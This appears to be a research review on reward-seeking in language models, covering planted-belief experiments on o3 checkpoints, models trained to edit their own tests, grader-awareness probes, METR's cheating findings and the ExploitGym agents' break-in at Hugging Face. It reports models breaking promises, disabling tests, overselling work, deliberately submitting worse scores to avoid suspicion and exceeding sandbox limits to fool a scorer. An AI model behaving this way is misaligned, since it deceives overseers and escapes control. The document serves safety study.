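Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs before the test. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, all set in a world where a certain claim is true. They then used these documents to finetune the model they wanted to test, as if the documents were ordinary pretraining text, so the test prompt didn't need to include what the grader rewards.

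Most of the claims were about trivial points of programming style. In Python, for example, a list can be built with a for-loop over several lines or with a "list comprehension" in one. In one of the documents, a script for an instructional video, solutions with list comprehensions pass 96% of a grader's quality checks. The researchers limited the documents to describing what graders and other parties prefer. If the documents had also shown AI models obeying those preferences, the tested model could simply have imitated those models.

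In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) first tried changing one belief at a time, but this did not work. They gave one model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, documents in which EU law requires comprehensions. It wrote more comprehensions because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law. Models trained to please different parties shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described. A model whose only goal is to help its user could similarly infer that if the grader rewards comprehensions, users probably like them too. The paper adds that the documents might simply make comprehensions come to mind more easily.

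They solved this by setting the parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Both copies read about equally much about each style and each party, and the measure is the difference between them:

gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (share when the grader rewards loops)

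Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points, and the model is following the grader. A model that favours comprehensions regardless of the grader or users might write them 90% of the time in both copies, for a gap of 0. A model that follows users would write them 30% of the time in the first copy and 80% in the second, for a gap of −50 points.

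Percentage points are misleading near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. A rise from 98% to 99%, for example, is only one point but roughly doubles the odds. Højmark and colleagues therefore use the difference in log-odds for most comparisons. The odds of a comprehension are 4 to 1 in the first copy and 3 to 7 in the second, so the change of belief multiplies the odds by about 9.3. The difference in log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.2.

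They also used two other style choices: whether code uses single or double quotation marks, and whether it handles errors gracefully or stops at once. Besides conflicts between the grader and users, they tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and a fictional EU regulation. The regulation served as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow it. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, about 4,600 for each of its two beliefs.

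Each reported rate comes from a single finetuned copy, so chance differences between training runs could affect it. To check, the researchers trained five copies of a smaller model on the same pair of beliefs, and the final rates were within 4 points of each other. The true variation may be larger, because the five sets of documents overlapped heavily and the check used an earlier recipe, but it is unlikely to account for gaps of 50 points or more.

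### Models trained to please a known party

A measure of this kind needs testing on models whose aims are known. Højmark and colleagues made three such models from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For each, they instructed gpt-oss-120b to act for one party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership) in tasks where the three disagreed, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing that party were its own aim, and finetuned a copy on the result.

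On a set of short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. When the researchers set the grader against users, for instance, the grader-pleasing model favoured the grader by 81 points. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had worked less well than the training used for the other two models. The user-pleasing model still favoured the grader less than the original had.

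This explanation is plausible, but it makes the size of a single gap hard to interpret. The documents about the grader might also be more convincing than those about users, which would shift every gap in the same direction. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence, because both versions were given the same documents.

### The gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from the capabilities training of o3. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two opposite beliefs. They ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks and averaged the results.

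From the early to the late checkpoints, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involves breaking a promise. It was smaller, and for some pairs uncertain or absent, on a set of ethical dilemmas and on agentic exercises.

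Uneven recall may be one reason. After finetuning, models could reliably state the planted beliefs when asked directly, but in some environments they rarely mentioned them while working. A small gap can therefore mean either that the model doesn't care about the grader or that it didn't think of the documents. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they acknowledge that they could not tell these explanations apart in an unfamiliar model.

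The gap might also rise just because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The flat gaps between the other parties don't rule this out by themselves, since better absorption would magnify an existing preference for the grader without creating one where none existed. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility separately, along with longer reasoning and several others, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise.

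### A promise that depends on the grader

Nobody is harmed by a list comprehension, so the researchers also planted beliefs about honesty. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The test was a coding task that requires a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use it. These are the rates at which the model made the promise and then broke it, with the last column calculated from the rounded rates:

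| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | about 2 times |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | about 68 times |

The late checkpoint had broken promises at nearly the same rate before reading any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when it believed that the grader valued honesty, even though its developers' leadership wanted the task finished in that version. In both versions, it followed the grader's supposed preference over that of its developers. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its initial rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

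In a second test, the model had to choose between reporting readings truthfully, which would have bad consequences for it, and falsifying them. Beliefs about the grader again made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which will fail unless the model edits the file. It makes the promise and then breaks it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, so it isn't typical of the model's reasoning, but it fits the rates in the table.

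This is much stronger evidence than the model's talk about reward, because the researchers changed the belief and the behaviour changed with it. However, the checkpoints come from a single training run and had not yet had safety training, and OpenAI never released the model in that form. Most of the tasks were short programming tasks, where training has given models plenty of practice at satisfying a grader. Finetuning on thousands of documents might also alter a model in ways unrelated to the planted belief, and the researchers did not check for this broadly. How often released models seek reward in ordinary use is disputed.

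### Models that had learned to edit their tests

Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Unit tests determined the reward, and both models had learned to edit the test files. If they had learned only this, documents about list comprehensions and graders should affect them no more than they affect the original models.

The documents had a larger effect on the models that had learned to cheat. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. This difference between the models matches the impression Redwood Research had before seeing a measurement of this kind, that gpt-oss-120b had become reward-seeking faster and more thoroughly. Kimi's results were less consistent on other tasks, and on the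 promise task its gaps were smaller or negative, with wide margins of error. The documents also concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little effect on a model from another company.

A habit of editing test files doesn't explain why a model would change the way it builds lists. Training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something more general, close to "do what the grader likes". Marks and colleagues had deliberately instilled a similar aim, partly through documents about reward models. Here the aim apparently arose from training that rewarded cheating, and documents about graders came only afterwards.

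A bad self-image could still explain this result, because a model that had come to see itself as the sort of AI that games its graders might also copy their taste in programming style. The style experiment did not test models that believed the grader now penalises cheating, which could have separated these explanations.

### Graders in the activations

Anthropic has looked for beliefs about graders inside its models using a natural language autoencoder, a network trained to turn a model's activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a study of tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning. The researchers decoded the activations at 50 random tokens in each episode, and a Claude model judged whether any of the descriptions referred to a grader.

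In about 5% of the episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader, but some of those prompts did mention grading, and many of the cases may be harmless. Anthropic does not regard these figures as precise. The method covers few of the tokens in an episode and may miss some cases, and the autoencoder can generate false details.

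Some early snapshots of Opus 4.8 reasoned more explicitly about graders. In one episode, the user wanted to add a post to a scheduling tool and keep hashtags out of its text. The model listed what "the grader probably checks" and ticked off the items, though it had not been told there was a grader. Anthropic saw no clear instances of similar reasoning in the final model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, tests whether such representations affect behaviour. The researchers studied another version of the model, which differed from the released one in important ways, and sorted its coding environments by the risk that it could exploit a language-model grader. In the risky environments, signs of grader awareness increased during training, though most showed only that the model expected a grade. A second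 method, which compared the activations with those produced by sentences about being graded, gave broadly similar results to the autoencoder, but a third did not find the relevant features.

The researchers then computed how the model's activations differed between a phrase about an assistant writing code and a longer phrase in which the assistant was also being graded or was exploiting its judge. They weakened the model's representation of the grader by shifting its activations in the direction from the longer phrase towards the shorter one while it worked. They kept the shift small enough that output quality hardly suffered.

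The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, drew less attention to its own good conduct and declared less often that it was following the user's instructions, all of which it often did in these environments. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most of all when the researchers used the phrase about a coding style that exploits a language model judge. The content of its solutions changed much less than their presentation.

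So the representation contributes to the model's behaviour, which probes alone could not have shown. But, as with the mouse and its cheese, the edit doesn't show the model's motive. A model that wanted to help people could also use its knowledge of the grader as a clue to what people want. And losing any habit that its graders liked would lower the model's reward, whatever its reason for having that habit.

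In transcripts of Anthropic's internal use, the model showed little sign of thinking about graders. The researchers also rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became less frequent and reward fell, but grader awareness dropped only modestly, so the model must also have been responding to other features of the prompts. Anthropic found no large increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed grader awareness, and does not think this awareness was significantly harming the model's alignment.

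### Wanting reward for itself or for something else

None of these methods shows whether a model seeks its grader's approval as an end or a means. Planting opposite beliefs gives the same result in either case, as long as the model thinks a grader is watching.

In a discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* about whether the number test could do better, one commenter argued that it works somewhat like an honest test. A coherent schemer would avoid following such an obvious hint, because doing so reveals its misalignment. The commenter concluded that the late o3 checkpoint was probably close to a model that simply wants reward on the current episode.

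One of the researchers disagreed. At that stage, o3 had not had any training that penalised it for looking misaligned. It also often convinced itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers intended it to act on the hint. A schemer might reasonably conclude that such a minor offence would not lead to serious retraining, and pursue the reward. The usual solution is a better honest test, but almost any mention of reward led this model to speculate about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted.

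The objection seems right about the test. Showing a disposition that a schemer would probably hide is some evidence that a model isn't scheming, but much weaker evidence if the model saw no reason to hide it. The same researcher doubts that this checkpoint was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it couldn't yet do long tasks. That reason won't apply to models that can work for a day or more.

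### Turner's prediction

Turner's prediction that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser would fail if one system met three criteria.

The results do not meet the first criterion, which requires the model to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The 87% rate of promise-breaking is high enough, but the model completed its task by breaking its promise, so it gave up honesty for reward, not the task. The experiments on programming style don't test this choice either, because the model could complete the task in either style. The number test comes closer, since an odd number earns the supposed reward and fails the only task. But it is a single toy task, and the model may not have seen the hint as a real reward. On the tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed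 at the grader in at most 42% of transcripts.

The second criterion requires the behaviour to come from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. The o3 checkpoints come close to meeting it. Their sensitivity to the grader grew during a real production run, and the documents that revealed it described graders' preferences without showing any model acting on them. The main reservation is that standard training also includes later safety training, which reduced at least some of the behaviour. The three models trained to please a chosen party don't meet the criterion, because their developers finetuned them on demonstrations.

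The third criterion requires the system to try to influence the reward signal itself. The late o3 checkpoint did what it thought the grader liked, and sometimes opened the grading script to find out, but neither changes the signal. Redwood Research's models did edit the tests that determined their reward, which arguably meets this criterion. However, training had directly rewarded those edits, and nobody has shown that the models would choose reward over the task across diverse tasks. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from another Anthropic system card, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in a test, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. Deceiving whoever checks the score is the kind of behaviour this criterion requires, but this was a single case.

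No system in these experiments meets all three criteria, so the results don't refute Turner's prediction. This is partly because the criteria require more than reward-seeking. The late o3 checkpoint did follow its supposed grader over its developers and users, and it had become more inclined to do so during ordinary reinforcement learning. Someone who took Turner's 2022 essay as a reason to expect models to ignore their graders would not have predicted this. His second prediction, that such behaviour depends on stereotypes about AI in the training text, is still open because every model in these experiments had been trained on text about AI before its reinforcement learning.

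## Language models in evaluations and in ordinary use

Outside controlled experiments, evidence on whether language models pursue reward comes from evaluations and ordinary use. In 2026, evaluators caught OpenAI's models cheating on difficult tests, in one case by breaking into another company's systems. But many people used one of the same models for everyday programming and rarely saw it cheat.

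### A model that cheated too much to measure

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR (2026) gave these tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR did not publish the rate.

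METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
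|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating makes the estimate especially uncertain because it removes all the data on several long tasks.

An evaluation score doesn't update the model's weights, so there was no reward in the strict sense. METR also usually gave no credit for cheating that it detected. But a model that couldn't solve a task honestly lost nothing by trying to cheat. The cheating could therefore be a habit from training, or an attempt to get a high score by a model that expected not to be caught. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

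### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure, but it did not know which model was responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally and had reduced their safeguards for the test.

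In this test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents made contact through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. An internal research model accounted for roughly 95% of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

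OpenAI's first account described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said that they had wanted to steal its solutions. Later investigations found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how a scorer would check their work. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, and they could have got full marks by submitting them. But they had read the published description of the benchmark and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "failed metagame" because the effort did nothing for their scores.

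The agents did not act like score maximisers, because they passed up available full marks. But their actions closely followed what they believed about the grader. They were seeking reward based on a mistaken belief, and someone who knew only the real scoring rule would not have predicted their behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined the attack. An agent could have several reasons:

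| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels in detail. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of their analysis, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

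Wanting a high score on their own tasks doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some deliberately risked failing their tasks to run experiments for the others. Some set up scripts that would report on the scorer after their own run had ended, when the information could no longer help them. Many of these agents believed that seeing the flag had already spoiled their chances, so they thought they were risking little, but that doesn't explain why they helped when they had nothing to gain. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents work in teams. A learned habit of cooperating could explain the sacrifices too.

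The agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their task. A few refused to take part, one because the attack was "clearly unethical", but over 90% of those active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

Two causes stand out in OpenAI's account. First, many tasks may have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Second, during a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced this. One agent that was supposed to recreate a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward.

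The attempts to deceive the scorer resemble the behaviour that Turner's third criterion for a reward optimiser requires. They don't meet the first criterion, which requires a clear choice between the task and the reward, because an agent given an impossible task can't choose to complete it.

OpenAI later measured how often its models compromise infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the software and system prompt that ChatGPT uses in production. A model's behaviour evidently depends on more than its weights, and a result from one setting may be a poor predictor of behaviour in another.

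### What reward-seeking would look like at work

A blogger who uses GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day argued in 2026 that the model does not respond to every request by looking for a way to cheat. Someone who knew only METR's results would expect it to do so, and to be nearly useless as a result. Much of the blogger's use consists of discussions about software design, which have no hidden answer to find. A model that took such a discussion for a test might still search the web for the "right" design, but GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't. When it gets an ordinary coding task, it writes the code, and it is so reluctant to change existing tests that the blogger often has to push it to delete outdated ones.

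The argument is that the hypothesis of unconditional reward-seeking predicts more reward-seeking in ordinary use than is plausible. A model that treated every conversation as a graded exercise would waste time and money on strategies that worked in training but can't work for a real user, and few people would pay for it.

The blogger's own hypothesis is that models recognise "graded episodes", such as training tasks and benchmark questions, and pursue the grade only in those episodes. Such episodes tend to have a well-defined task, an automatic score and no human taking part. Similarly, a student who studied the examiner's habits at school may stop doing so in a job but keep the skills that school taught. The hypothesis would explain why more training on graded tasks seems to have made the models better at software design without making them cheat at it. The models would also resemble the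 reward-seekers that fall back on other motives when a grade seems unlikely.

In the blogger's work with Claude models, a model placed in a loop that showed it a score after each attempt focused narrowly on the score and found solutions that satisfied the scoring rule but missed its purpose. When the blogger instead gave the model the same rule to read as a guide to what was wanted, its solutions were much better. The blogger calls this evidence anecdotal and has not studied it systematically.

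### Habits that survive the evidence against them

Reinforcement learning can leave a model with two kinds of unwanted behaviour, reflexes and flexible pursuit. A reflex is a habit that persists even when the model learns that the habit no longer serves any purpose. In flexible pursuit, the model changes its behaviour when it learns that its grader rewards something else.

Verbal tics are an example of reflexes. Many models have stock phrases and mannerisms that probably scored well with a language-model grader in training. If a user tells Claude Fable 5 that a mannerism is annoying and has the opposite of its intended effect, the model will agree, and may explain eloquently why the user is right, but it then has great difficulty stopping. If it were trying to please this user, it would drop the mannerism.

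This doesn't rule out every kind of pursuit. If the grader in training rewarded the phrase regardless of what the user thought of it, a model that still wanted to please that grader would also keep using it. Distinguishing this from a reflex would require changing what the model believes about the grader, not just what it knows about the user. Anthropic found that weakening Fable 5's representation of the grader made some such habits less frequent, which suggests that even a fixed habit can depend on a thought about grading.

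Hacking could also be a reflex. Suppose every training environment had the same weakness, and one command always exploited it. The trained model might start each session on a user's computer with that command, even though it refers to a folder that doesn't exist there. This would be irritating but fairly harmless, and a model that could do nothing else would never have got into Hugging Face. The ExploitGym agents kept going for days, changing their plans whenever one failed.

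The boundary between reflexes and pursuit may not be sharp. One critic pointed out that more varied training could make reflexes respond to so many features of a situation that they amount to pursuit. Still, the distinction is useful for a particular behaviour and a particular piece of evidence, because researchers can supply the evidence and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Misbehaviour in ordinary sessions

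Other experienced users have a worse impression. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, reports in the essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that models often oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. Greenblatt sees this mostly on larger and harder tasks, and often runs agents for long periods without supervision. He expects fewer such problems when someone works closely with the model on typical programming. Both impressions may therefore be accurate, each for a different kind of work.

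Measurements from real use are better than either impression. Researchers had a language model judge 8,600 transcripts of coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from their own work. They looked for overselling and for "monitor evasion", where the agent weakens review or monitoring without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one pattern, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable the tests and then quietly did so. In the public dataset, 1.9% of sessions had severe monitor evasion and 1.8% had severe overselling.

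If 1.9% of sessions involve a severe case of monitor evasion, and sessions are independent and equally risky, someone who runs 50 sessions has a 38% chance of having no such case. Someone who runs 500 will almost certainly have at least one, but may not notice it. So one person may never see a model cheat even if the rate is high enough to matter across millions of sessions. The figures exclude milder cases and depend on the judgement of language models, although the researchers used a second model to challenge each finding of severity.

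These rates are far lower than we would expect if models sought reward at any cost in every session. But they don't show why the remaining cases occurred. An agent may claim that tests passed in order to look successful, because such claims earned reward in training and became a habit, or because it has lost track of what it did. The study's definition of overselling doesn't require intent.

A researcher who had studied metagaming in o3 objected to the blogger's reliance on personal experience, and argued that models regularly game their tasks in everyday coding. The researcher also cited the experiment with opposite beliefs about graders as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. The blogger already accepted that evidence, and agreed that what a user sees depends on how that user works. They still disagreed, mostly about how far behaviour on graded tasks predicts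 behaviour elsewhere.

A more serious objection is that training can reward software design directly, which the blogger had treated as impossible. Developers can have a language model score designs against a written rubric, and the researcher would be surprised if they never did. Another critic guessed that most of the helpful behaviour of coding agents comes from reinforcement learning on realistic tasks, some of which start in the middle of a real session. If an agent can't easily guess the grader's criteria, the simplest way to score well may be to do what the user wants.

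If this is right, a reward-seeker could be pleasant to work with, so good behaviour in ordinary sessions is weaker evidence against reward-seeking than it first seems. The hypothesis also becomes harder to test, because pursuing the grade and pursuing the user's wishes would then look the same.

Some of the contrast has simpler explanations. A model that cheats risks being caught, so it may cheat only when it is stuck, which fits the large share of unsolved tasks in the ExploitGym incident. Benchmarks also tend to involve long unsupervised runs, whereas most users check in often. A comparison of graded and ungraded work needs to keep difficulty and supervision the same.

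### An agent whose tests will not count

Suppose a coding agent has learned to pass tests by treating their inputs as special cases, and a developer tells it that the test results will not count. If it keeps writing special cases, the behaviour looks like a reflex. If it stops, it may have been pursuing the grade, or it may just be helpful, since the developer no longer wants it to pass the tests.

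To separate these, the developer could add that the grader likes long reports, while the user has asked for short ones. The accounts then make different predictions, provided that the agent believes what it hears:

| Account of the agent | Tests don't count | The grader also likes long reports, the user short ones |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Keeps adding special cases | Keeps adding special cases, and its reports don't change |
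| Pursues the grade everywhere | Stops, and looks for what does count | Writes long reports |
| Pursues the grade only when a task looks graded | Looks for what counts in a benchmark, and simply works on the code in an ordinary session | Writes long reports only in a benchmark |
| Wants to help the user | Works on the code | Writes short reports |

The developer would need to run both versions on equally difficult tasks in two settings, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like a user's normal session. Long reports in both settings would support reward-seeking in general, while long reports only in the benchmark would support the blogger's hypothesis. A real model may well show a mixture, such as special cases that persist in both settings and reports that change between them.

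The proviso about belief is hard to meet, because mentioning a grader makes an ordinary session look like a test, and o3 sometimes treated statements about a grader as bluffs. Training the belief into the model beforehand, as Højmark and colleagues did, would avoid both problems. Their results favour flexible pursuit on short coding tasks, but they did not compare benchmark-like prompts with real users' sessions.

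The ExploitGym agents were in a similar position by accident. They believed that a flag they hadn't earned would not be counted, so they tried to obtain or fake whatever they thought would count. They behaved as flexible pursuit predicts, in a setting that looked thoroughly like a test.

A setting can resemble ordinary work and still contain a score. *Chasing the Public Score* studied coding agents whose user repeatedly pressed them to improve a visible score while the file with the correct labels was in their workspace. On a simple classification task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the labels within ten rounds. Telling such agents halfway through that the visible score no longer counts would help show why they use the labels. They should stop if they were pursuing the score, but continue if they have a habit of using any labels they find.

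### When the model suspects a test

Comparing models' behaviour in tests and in ordinary use is harder if the models can tell which is which. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI lab would sabotage safety research. Because the models might recognise the test, the researchers also examined how well they could distinguish evaluation from deployment and how inclined they were to do so.

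A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It may cheat more on a test of ability because it expects a score, and behave better on a test of alignment because it expects its conduct to be checked. METR's results may therefore overstate how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheats when working for users, while a clean record on an alignment test may understate how often a model misbehaves.

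METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about its evaluation environment, so neither distortion can be ruled out for this model.

Evaluators can look only at runs in which the model voices no suspicion of being tested, but few such runs remain if it usually suspects a test. If it voiced suspicion in 95% of 1,000 runs, 50 would remain, and a 2% rate of misbehaviour would produce one case among them on average. The model might also have suspected a test in some of those 50 runs without writing it down.

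A model that often suspects it is being tested may still behave the same way in tests and in ordinary use, because it may suspect a test just as often in both. Evaluators therefore need to compare its suspicion and its behaviour across the two settings. They can replay real conversations as tests, which leaves the model few clues that it is being tested, or examine real sessions afterwards, as the study of coding transcripts did.

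METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed far less of this behaviour, METR would worry more that the model had learned to avoid detection.
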